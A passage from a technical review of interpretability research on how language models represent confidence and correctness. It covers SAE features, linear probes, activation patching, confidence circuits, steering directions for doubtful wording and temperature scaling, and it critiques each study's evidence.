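The regression does worse than a coin toss partly because it often predicts no change, which the researchers count as a wrong sign. It reads only the last token, so it misses features active earlier in the prompt. On new prompts, features chosen by attribution also had larger effects than features chosen by a rank test in every combination of model and task.

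These results concern the probability of an answer, not entropy or calibration, but they include both models that Patel and colleagues studied. A large d is therefore a reason to test a feature, but it is weak evidence of the size, or even the direction, of the feature's effect. The results for the 55 suppressed features are more reliable because the researchers measured the effect of suppressing each one before choosing it. For the error features, ranking candidates by attribution to accuracy might find some that have an effect.

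Lamsiyah and colleagues note that redundancy can hide a feature's role. Suppressing error features one at a time might therefore change nothing, even if the model relied on them together.

A feature can also disappear when someone rewords the question. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features on each token, and measured how often features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Among features active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, the share that stayed active fell from 65% to 50% as k rose from 32 to 128, even though the SAE reproduced the activations more accurately. Features active on at least half of the tokens were much more stable.

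Features are lost at the cutoff between those an SAE keeps and those it discards. Suppose an SAE keeps the three highest-scoring features, and the scores are 5.0, 3.1, 2.02 and 2.01. A slight change of wording can swap the last two, so the third feature drops out although its score has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues found that the features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, and other SAE designs set the cutoff differently. Even so, paraphrasing the MMLU questions would be a simple way to test whether the features Patel and colleagues found depend on meaning or wording.

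### Linear probes and the direction of correctness

A researcher who only wants to know whether a model's activations contain information about correctness doesn't need an SAE. A linear probe uses every entry of the residual stream x at once:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the output is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The vector w is a direction in the residual stream, and s measures how far the activations lie along it. If s is 1, the probe predicts a 73% chance that the answer is right.

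In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and gave the models prewritten right and wrong answers to read. The probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones using the last token of each answer, with an AUROC of 0.80 in GPT-2 Small and up to 0.97 in the larger models. The researchers kept all the answers to a question together in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing the question.

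The signal has a simple structure. Cho and colleagues looked for the few directions in which activations vary most closely with correctness, and every model did best with between two and eight of them. In GPT-2 Small, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. Within this small space, a trained probe was hardly better than comparing the distances to two points, the average activation for right answers and the average for wrong ones:

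P(right) = e^(−distance to "right") / (e^(−distance to "right") + e^(−distance to "wrong"))

An answer at a distance of 3 from the "right" average and 4 from the "wrong" one would again get 73%.

Cho and colleagues also moved Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction, which changed the model's error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Random directions changed it by less than one point, so the probe's direction affects the answers, though modestly. Erasing the direction reduced the probe's AUROC to chance in all five models tested. That result concerns detection and does not show that the model needs the direction to answer correctly.

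A probe trained on one dataset often fails on another. Probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. On HaluEval, a set of invented and genuine answers, a probe trained on TruthfulQA did worse than chance, while one trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions these two probes learned were almost at right angles. Correctness may have a separate direction for each kind of question, and joint training can partly reconcile these directions.

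The advantage of internal signals over simpler methods also depends on the questions. In Qwen2-7B, comparing distances achieved an AUROC of 0.93 on TruthfulQA, while P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, achieved 0.48. Both methods scored above 0.9 on three ordinary datasets. Internal signals were therefore most useful where the model assigns high confidence to false answers.

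### One direction, many features

Cho and colleagues also tested whether single SAE features correlate with correctness, using an SAE with 24,576 features for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. They found that 307 features correlated significantly after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so that feature explains 5.7% of the variance in correctness. Linear probes explained more than 35%, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many features.

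This result is compatible with the three features that predicted correctness in Llama, though the two seem to conflict. A signal can lie along one direction of the residual stream and still involve many SAE features, because the SAE may have no single feature that points in that direction. Suppose the direction is the sum of 100 features at right angles to each other, each contributing a tenth of its length. Together they reproduce the direction exactly, since 100 × 0.1² = 1, but each accounts for only 1% of its squared length. A probe would find the signal in one step, while a search through the individual features would find only weak traces of it.

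The effect sizes are also closer than they look. If two groups are equally large, a d of 0.8 means the feature explains 14% of the variance between them, and less if the groups differ in size. Every mixed feature was below that. In both studies, then, no single feature predicts much about whether an answer is right, and Patel and colleagues combined three to reach their AUROC of 0.787.

The comparison with GPT-2 is also weaker than it looks, because it sets one feature (6%) against a probe (35%) that uses all 768 entries of the residual stream. Six uncorrelated features at 6% each would match the probe. The feature came from layer 6, but the signal was clearest in the last layer, which the best probe for GPT-2 Small used. Cho and colleagues write that no SAE was available for a later layer, but Guo and colleagues cite the same release as covering the residual stream at every layer. The tasks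 also differed, since GPT-2 was given answers that someone else had written, while Llama's features predicted whether its own answer would be right.

Uncertainty seems to be concentrated in fewer features than correctness. Single uncertainty features separated confident from uncertain questions almost perfectly, and one dense pair in Gemma 2 2B strongly affects entropy. This is somewhat expected, because the residual stream determines the model's entropy. The last layers must therefore contain information about entropy, but they may not contain information about whether the answer is right.

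Researchers could train a probe to predict correctness from Llama's full residual stream at layer 18, then see how many SAE features a classifier needs to match it. The correctness signal would be concentrated in a few features if three were nearly enough, and distributed if the classifier kept improving up to hundreds.

### Kinds of uncertainty

A single uncertainty score does not distinguish a vague question from a missing fact. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) divide uncertainty into ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They look for a direction in the residual stream for each kind, without using SAEs or labelled answers.

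The researchers start from published lists of words that express doubt or certainty and assign the words to the four kinds. Each word's row in the unembedding matrix corresponds to a direction in the residual stream at the end of the model. To find the matching direction in an earlier layer, they use the average effect that a small change in that layer has on the final layer. They average the directions for the doubt words of each kind, subtract the average for the certainty words, and adjust the four results to be at right angles to each other.

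To check whether models distinguish these kinds of uncertainty, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which one prompt caused one kind without naming it. They then translated the difference in activations between the two prompts back into words. The pairs for ambiguity produced "ambiguous", those for conflicting evidence produced "controversial", and those for incompleteness produced "cannot" and "unable".

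To score a whole answer, Braun and colleagues measure how closely the activations at the end of the model's reasoning align with the four directions, and multiply this by the average entropy of the reasoning tokens. They tested the score on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Wrong answers tend to come after longer reasoning, and the number of tokens alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.686. They therefore also compared answers of similar length:

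| AUROC among answers of similar length | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Average entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Alignment with the four directions | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Alignment × average entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The product does better than either factor alone in all three models, so the directions contain some information about errors that entropy lacks. The gains are small, and Braun and colleagues warn against treating the score as a calibrated safety detector.

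These figures test the combined score, not the division into kinds. Braun and colleagues can also assign each token a share of the four kinds. For example, when Qwen3.5 answers whether Hamlet was left-handed, the tokens where it states that Shakespeare never specifies this are assigned mostly to incompleteness. But the shares add up to 100% even for a token that points away from all four directions, so a result of "mostly ambiguity" does not mean that the model is unsure.

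Adding one of the directions to the residual stream could make a model hesitate over simple questions, which suggests that the directions affect what it writes. The published examples do not establish that each direction produces only its own kind of doubt. Researchers could test this by writing questions that are uncertain for a known reason, such as one with two possible readings, one with a missing detail, and one with two contradictory documents. If each direction is specific to one kind of doubt, the matching direction should be the most active in each case, and subtracting it should reduce that kind of doubt more than the others.

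## Circuits behind the confidence a model states

A model predicts the words or number that state its confidence the same way it predicts any other text. Somewhere between the answer and the rating, the network has to use what it has computed about the question to make, for example, "90" more likely than "30". Researchers have looked for where in the prompt this happens and which components raise the number. They have also tested whether changing those components brings stated confidence closer to accuracy.

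### Computed on request or stored in advance

A model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, from the question and the answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result in the residual stream, and retrieve it when asked. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind call these accounts just-in-time computation and cached retrieval, and test them mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

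The prompt shows the model a trivia question and its answer from an earlier run, then asks for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The activations at the newline after the answer can't depend on a request that comes later. If changing those activations changes the rating, they must already hold information that the model uses to rate its answer. The ratings were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 on 7,858 questions.

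### Corrupting the answer and restoring one position

Activation patching tests whether the activations at one place in the network are enough to bring back a behaviour that the researchers have disrupted. It takes three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the researchers record the model's activations and change nothing.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the vectors that enter the first layer at the answer tokens with averages from 100 other prompts. The model can no longer tell what the answer was.
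3. In the patched run, they corrupt the answer again but copy the clean activations back in at one position and one layer.

They then calculate how much of the lost confidence returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If confidence is 0.95 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.27 in the patched run, recovery is 0.22/0.90, or 24%.

The researchers used 200 answers that Gemma had rated with high confidence. Corruption lowered the ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token right after it recovered nothing (−1.4%). The table gives the paper's abbreviations for the positions, along with results from steering, in which the researchers added a direction for high or low confidence:

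| Position | Abbreviation | Effect of steering | Recovery from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | AC (answer colon) | None | None |
| Newline just after the answer | PANL (post-answer newline) | Strongest in layers 21–25 | Partial, highest at layer 25 |
| The token after that newline | PANL+1 | None | None |
| Colon inside the rating instructions | FCC (first confidence colon) | None | Not tested |
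| Last token of the prompt | CC (confidence colon) | Strongest in layers 30–35 | Almost complete, after layer 30 |

The near-complete recovery at the last token is the least surprising result, because the unembedding matrix produces the rating directly from that position. The order of the layers is more informative, because the newline matters several layers before the last token does, as expected if the model stores confidence at the newline and retrieves it later.

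Restoring the newline recovers only part of the confidence, and the researchers give two reasons for this. They restored one position at one layer, while the corrupted answer still affected every other position. Cached retrieval may also be one of several overlapping mechanisms, though they consider it the dominant one in the settings they tested.

### From the answer to the newline to the rating

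To test whether the newline holds a confidence signal or a general description of the answer, the researchers copied its activations from one question into another. Gemma's confidence fell when a question with a high rating received activations from one with a low rating, and rose when the swap was reversed. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused much smaller shifts. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same throughout, so the newline must carry something about confidence that transfers between questions.

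The researchers also blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that calls for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the last token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the last token's attention to the newline changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. This suggests that information moves from the answer to the newline, and then to the last token.

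Information about the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the newline. In the longer prompt, stopping all later tokens from reading the answer changed the first token of 70% of ratings. Letting only the newline read the answer reduced this to 40%, still far above the 10% for an irrelevant token. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers, averaging out the newline had no effect beyond the control. Probes also detected information about the rating in the model's reasoning text, so the last token could probably get it from there.

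The first line of the prompt tells the model that it will see an answer it gave before, which might hint that an evaluation will follow. The rating instructions also came first when Gemma originally wrote the answers. The experiments therefore show that the model has evaluated the answer before it reads the request, but they don't show that it does so in an ordinary chat where nobody mentions confidence.

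### What the stored signal contains

The researchers tested whether Gemma stores only how probable its answer tokens were. They summarised those probabilities in six ways, such as the average and the lowest. Together the summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the newline explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model's evaluation of how well the answer fits the question captures more than token probability.

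A richer signal is not necessarily more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for stated confidence. Some of the additional variance may reflect how the model tends to rate certain kinds of answers, whether or not they are right. This would fit Miao and Ungar's finding that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are almost at right angles.

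### Finding the components that inflate confidence

Gemma 3 27B used both ends of its rating scale, but many smaller models rarely express doubt. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the components behind such ratings in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used MMLU as well as PopQA and NQOpen, two sets of factual questions without answer options.

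The model first answers a question and then rates its answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues prepare a second prompt in which the true answer replaces the model's own and every other token stays the same. To compare the two prompts, they need a measure of confidence that they can trace back through the network. They use the target-set logit difference (TSLD), which they read at the last token of the prompt:

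TSLD = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

If the high numbers have an average logit of 14 and the low ones 6, TSLD is 8. If the true answer changes these averages to 11 and 7, TSLD falls to 4. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change TSLD, so it measures only how much the model favors high numbers over low ones. On PopQA, changes in TSLD correlated with changes in the models' stated confidence (0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama).

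The true answer lowered TSLD on some questions, raised it on others and made little difference on the rest. Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit using only questions where TSLD fell sharply, which are unusual because the model is less confident in the right answer than in its own wrong one.

The swap also replaces the model's own answer with one it did not give, so truth is not the only thing that changes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models give up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Zhao and colleagues' prompts still present the true answer as the model's own turn, so a change in who appears to have given the answer can't explain the fall in confidence. But the model may have assigned the true answer a low probability when it answered the question. The search could therefore find components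 that raise confidence in any answer the model gives a high probability, and these would also raise confidence when the model is right.

### Edge attribution with integrated gradients

Zhao and colleagues treat the model as a graph in which attention heads and whole MLPs are the nodes. An edge connects two components if one writes to the residual stream and the other reads from it later. Testing each edge by ablation would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so they estimate its effect from gradients, with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). For an edge from component a to component b, the score is

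score(a→b) = (1/m) Σₖ [∂TSLD/∂(input of b) at xₖ] · [output of a with the wrong answer − output of a with the true answer]

The last bracket is the difference in a's output between the two prompts, and the gradient measures how strongly a small change in b's input affects TSLD. The sum runs over m = 5 points xₖ between the activations for the true answer and those for the wrong one.

Averaging over several points helps because a single gradient can mislead. Suppose an activation is 0 with the true answer and 2 with the wrong one, and TSLD rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The real effect is 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that used only this gradient would score the edge at zero. At activations of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, which gives a score of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, much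 closer to the real effect.

The researchers rank components by adding up the scores of the edges connected to each one. The highest-ranked components in Qwen are nearly all MLPs in the last 12 of its 36 layers. In Llama, they include two attention heads in the middle layers and MLPs throughout the network.

### Testing the circuit

Qwen's graph has 527,743 edges and Llama's has 693,267. Zhao and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring edges and measured how much of the difference in TSLD between the two prompts remained. The top 2,000 to 3,000 edges were enough to recover 70% of it, and adding more raised the share above 85%. Removing the top 3,000 edges reduced TSLD by 74% to 79% on PopQA and NQOpen. In Qwen on PopQA, it fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

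The first result shows that a small share of the edges carries most of the signal. The second is harder to interpret, because a TSLD of zero only means that the model favors neither high nor low numbers, which might also be true of a model too damaged to process the question. Removing 3,000 edges that matter for some other task would show how much of the fall in TSLD is specific to this circuit.

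Zhao and colleagues also tested components one at a time, replacing each one's output at the last token with the output it produces there when the prompt contains the true answer. The largest effects came from MLP 30 in Qwen and head 3 of layer 14 in Llama. Several of Llama's early MLPs had no effect despite their high attribution scores, and the researchers conclude that these MLPs only relay information.

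A simpler explanation for the early MLPs is that the last token is the same in both prompts, and little information about the answer can have reached it in the first few layers. An early MLP therefore produces nearly the same output there in both runs, so exchanging the two outputs changes almost nothing. If early MLPs matter, they probably do so at the answer tokens, which this ablation doesn't change. For the same reason, the test would miss information that the model stores at a newline after the answer, as Gemma does.

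Ablating Qwen's top ten components together reduced TSLD on PopQA by 8.5, while their separate effects add up to 20.3. This makes sense if the components pass the same signal along a chain, since blocking any one of them stops part of it. But eight of the ten are among the last 12 MLPs, and copying so much of the end of one run into another would make the two outputs similar on almost any task.

### A circuit for confidence or for ratings

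Zhao and colleagues report that at least 80% of the top ten components recur across datasets, and take this as a sign that each model has a fixed mechanism. In Qwen, the same eight components are in the top ten for all three datasets. In Llama, any two datasets share eight, but only seven are common to all three. One of those seven is the first MLP, which had no effect when ablated alone.

This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because late MLPs contribute to whatever the model writes next. On both PopQA and MMLU, eight of Qwen's top ten components are MLPs from the last 12 layers. Two random sets of eight from those 12 MLPs would share 8 × 8/12 ≈ 5.3 on average, and the actual sets share seven. The PopQA and NQOpen sets share all eight. The overlap exceeds chance, but by much less than a comparison with all the model's heads and MLPs would suggest.

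All three datasets also end with the same task of writing a number that rates an answer. An unrelated rating task would be the most useful control. For example, researchers could ask the model to rate how positive a film review is from 0 to 99, then search for the circuit that favours high numbers. If the same MLPs ranked highest, the circuit would be for ratings in general.

Zhao and colleagues did not run such a control. They compared Qwen's confidence circuit on PopQA with a circuit for retrieving facts, which extends through earlier and middle layers. They suggest that the model's real uncertainty arises where it retrieves facts, and that the confidence circuit fails to pass it on. But retrieving a fact doesn't involve writing a rating, so the two circuits would differ even if the confidence circuit were not specific to confidence.

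### Recalibration and the constant answer

To lower stated confidence, Zhao and colleagues changed the top ten components at the last token in two ways. Steering subtracts a direction v from each component's output h, where v is the average difference between the outputs for the wrong answers and those for the true ones:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength. Mean ablation uses the average from the prompts in which the true answer had sharply lowered confidence, so it pushes the rating down.

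The changes greatly reduced ECE on PopQA:

| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
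| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

A model can get a near-perfect ECE, even lower than 0.018, by always stating its overall accuracy. Before the intervention, Llama's average stated confidence on PopQA was about 77% and its ECE was 0.57. If it was overconfident across the whole scale, its accuracy was 0.77 − 0.57, or about 20%. A constant answer of 20% would then have a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, almost the same as the 0.161 measured with mean ablation.

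Llama's confidence after mean ablation therefore seems to contain almost no useful information about which answers are right. The remaining calibration error is too small to hide much of a gain from telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues also find that Llama's curve of accuracy against confidence moves much closer to perfect calibration, but a model that rates nearly every answer at about 20% would produce the same result. They report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether any small differences between the ratings are still informative.

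This outcome probably comes from the method. Mean ablation gives the ten components the same output for every question, so it removes whatever they contributed about a particular answer. Steering subtracts the same vector each time, which leaves that information in place. At a steering strength of 0.5, Llama's Brier score was 0.146, better than a constant answer would get, so its ratings still separated right from wrong answers to some extent. Raising the strength to 0.6 improved ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score to 0.161, so choosing the strength by ECE alone would select the less informative ratings.

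The same calculation puts Qwen's accuracy at about 17%. Always stating 17% confidence would then give a Brier score of 0.141, and steering at 0.5 did slightly better, with 0.130. Steering at 0.8 gave an ECE and a Brier score of 0.170 each. A model with 17% accuracy would get exactly these scores if it always stated zero confidence, because only its right answers would add to the error.

PopQA is also an easy dataset to improve on, since almost any reduction in confidence helps a model that states 77% confidence and is right 20% of the time. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the models were better calibrated to begin with. Mean ablation only reduced Llama's ECE on MMLU from 0.171 to 0.166, and it made the Brier score slightly worse. Qwen's best Brier score on MMLU after the intervention was 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 or less it would have scored by stating its overall accuracy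 as its confidence on every question.

### A direction for doubtful wording

Models also express confidence through wording, as when they write "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" instead of "Bournemouth". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls such wording. They had Llama 3.1 70B score how much doubt each answer expressed, then compared the questions that led to the most and the least doubtful answers:

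r = average activation for doubtful answers − average activation for assertive answers

The researchers took the activations at the last token of the question and rescaled the direction r to length 1. Adding r in several layers made the answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction from one dataset also worked on the other two.

To decide when a model should express doubt, Ji and colleagues used semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to the same question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy over the groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with the doubt in the model's wording was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA. When a detector flagged an answer as a likely hallucination, they added the direction with a strength of

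α = semantic uncertainty − doubt in the wording, but never below zero or above a set maximum

With both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, a question with a semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and a doubt score of 0.2 would get a strength of 0.6. If the two values were swapped, the strength would be zero, so the method can make answers more doubtful but never more assertive.

The table shows averages over TriviaQA, NQOpen and PopQA, before and after the intervention:

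| Model | Confidently wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, mostly because the models declined more questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, while wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7 points. The other 3.4 points were answers that were still wrong but now sounded uncertain.

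The new refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. Before the intervention, 60% of the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave were right, so declining another 8.8% of questions at random would have lowered the share of questions answered correctly by about 5.3 percentage points. The actual drop was 2.1 points. Doubt in the wording also rose more for wrong answers (from 0.49 to 0.61) than for right ones (from 0.17 to 0.20). Mean ablation, which left Llama's ratings nearly constant, produced no such improvement. The improvement depends on semantic entropy and the detector, which determine how strongly to steer each answer, while the direction itself only changes how the answer sounds.

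Part of the effect does not even depend on the direction. Ji and colleagues repeated the intervention in Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors:

| Dataset | Confidently wrong, no change | Random vector | Direction for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQOpen | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three-quarters of the reduction, perhaps because a random disturbance is often enough to change an answer the model was unsure of. On the other two datasets they produced 36% and 40% of it, so the direction accounts for most of the effect there.

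The direction may also have more to do with declining to answer than with degrees of doubt. Ji and colleagues note that before the intervention, the models rarely gave an answer while expressing doubt about it. Many of the doubtful responses used to find the direction may therefore have been refusals, and adding the direction could activate something like the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

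It is also unclear whether doubtful wording and low ratings share a mechanism. Ji and colleagues found their direction for doubt before the answer begins, where interventions had no effect on Gemma's later ratings. Researchers could test for a shared mechanism by adding this direction at the newline after a finished answer and then asking for a rating. If the rating fell, the two forms of confidence would share at least part of a signal.

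## From confidence features to calibrated outputs

A feature that lowers confidence improves calibration only where the model was overconfident. Engineers can also lower confidence without looking inside the model. In temperature scaling, they multiply all the logits by one number, chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described this as the simplest and fastest of the methods it tested, and often the most effective. To be worth using, an intervention on a model's internal features should therefore improve calibration more than temperature scaling does.

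### When less confidence lowers the loss

Let β be the scale, the number that multiplies the logits. The temperature is 1/β, so halving the logits means a temperature of 2. If y is the token that actually comes next, the loss is

L(β) = −βz_y + ln Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ)

The derivative of the first term is −z_y. The derivative of the second is the average of the logits, weighted by the probabilities p the model assigns at that scale. Together they give

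dL/dβ = Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z_y

This is the expected logit under the model minus the logit of the true token. When its average over many tokens is positive, a slightly lower scale reduces the loss.

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and an expected logit of 3.70. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit scale is therefore −0.30 if the first token comes next and +1.70 if the second does. If the first comes next 80% of the time and the second 20%, the average derivative is +0.10, so the model should be less confident. The best scale is 0.86, but it lowers the average loss only from 0.543 to 0.536. An entropy neuron that halved the logits would raise the average loss to 0.608, even though the model is overconfident.

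*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the second derivative of the loss with respect to the scale is the variance of the logits. A variance can't be negative, so the loss has a single lowest point, provided the model makes at least one mistake on the questions used for fitting. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as the scale grows. Fitting on a small set of questions can then make the model more overconfident.

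At the best scale, the average derivative is zero. This is a weaker condition than calibration because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half of a model's questions have two options with logits of 1 and 0, and the other half have two options with logits of 3 and 0:

| Logits | Confidence | Accuracy | Average derivative | Scale that would calibrate this half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
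| 1 and 0 | 73.1% | 88.9% | −0.158 | 2.08 |
| 3 and 0 | 95.3% | 90.0% | +0.158 | 0.73 |

The derivatives cancel, so the best single scale is 1 and temperature scaling leaves the outputs unchanged. The expected calibration error (ECE) is still 0.105 because the model is underconfident on one half of the data and overconfident on the other.

For a feature that lowers a single logit, the condition for reducing the loss is closer to calibration. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of "Austin" is the probability of "Austin", minus 1 if that token comes next. Averaged over the contexts where the feature is active, this is the average probability of "Austin" minus its actual frequency. A small push against "Austin" therefore reduces the loss exactly when the model overestimates that frequency. In the earlier Dallas example, a tiny push would help if "Austin" came next less than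 93.6% of the time, while the full push of 1.5 would help only if it came next less than about 87% of the time.

### A temperature that changes with the input

Mattei and Loureiro mention several methods in which a separate neural network sets a temperature for each input. An entropy neuron has a similar effect inside the language model because it shrinks all the logits by an amount that depends on its activation.

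Let s be how strongly the neuron shrinks the logits on a given token, and g the expected logit minus the true one. If the neuron's effect is small, with overall strength ε, it changes the average loss by

fall in loss ≈ ε × (average s × average g + covariance of s and g)

A fixed temperature can provide the first part. At the model's best scale, the average of g is zero and only the covariance remains, so the neuron improves calibration only if it is more active where the model is more overconfident. In the table above, a neuron active only on the second half would improve calibration, but one equally active on both halves would not.

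Researchers could test this by mean-ablating the entropy neurons and fitting separate temperatures to the ablated and intact models. If the intact model still had lower loss and expected calibration error (ECE), the neurons would be doing something a fixed temperature can't.

An input-dependent temperature can also improve AUROC. With two options per question, a single temperature leaves AUROC unchanged because it never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. The activations seem to contain the information needed to do better. Miao and Ungar found a direction whose reading correlated at 0.80 with how often a model got a question right over repeated attempts, even when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

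*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) uses a probe to control an intervention on attention heads while a model gives a yes-or-no rating of its confidence. In one cautious setting with Gemma 3 4B, the intervention corrected 9.5% of the cases where the model was confident in a wrong answer and disturbed 0.7% of those where it was confident in a right one. A fixed temperature couldn't do this because it moves the probability of "yes" towards 50% but never below it.

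### Calibration at each layer

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, studied where in the network calibration improves. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. They used the resulting predictions to calculate each layer's accuracy and ECE on multiple-choice questions, mainly from MMLU.

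In Phi-2, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31, Joshi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near the guessing level of 25% until layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose after layer 25, peaked around layer 28 and then fell through the final layer. The model thus became overconfident after its answers had settled, and the last layers partly corrected this with little change in accuracy. Joshi and colleagues call this the confidence correction phase and report similar curves for Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The timing fits the earlier finding that late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading token.

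The pattern was clearest on MMLU. On tests of grammar, cause and effect, and sentiment, accuracy kept rising through the later layers, so Joshi and colleagues could not separate gains in calibration from gains in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the model was underconfident throughout.

Readings from the middle layers also need caution. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) used the same technique and found that the top token in those layers is often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. This should matter less for the correction phase, which occurs in the last few layers.

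Joshi and colleagues then tested the role of the directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to zero. They rebuilt the matrix without its smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and ECE sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell slightly. However, this is weak evidence about entropy neurons. They act through the final normalisation, which comes before the rebuilt matrix, so they shrink the logits as much as before.

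To find a direction that controls calibration, Joshi and colleagues took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the residual stream, rescaled each change to length 1 and averaged them:

c = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁) / 3

Adding a multiple of the direction c to Phi-2's residual stream lowered expected calibration error (ECE) without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on MMLU's other subjects and on TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues show the size of these improvements only in graphs. The method did not consistently improve calibration in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, so the correction phase may be common even though this way of controlling it worked consistently only in Phi-2.

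Even in Phi-2, the effect may not be specific to this direction. Any added vector that lengthens the residual stream can shrink all the logits, as an entropy neuron does, and in an overconfident model that alone could lower ECE. The main experiments include neither a random vector of the same length nor a fitted temperature, and either would help to rule out this explanation.

### What post-training does

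Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* illustrates this with a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. The model could lower its loss by reducing its confidence in all such cases. If that change is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. Temperature scaling tests only one such change, applying the same rescaling to every prediction, but calibration requires that no adjustment based on the model's confidence can lower the loss.

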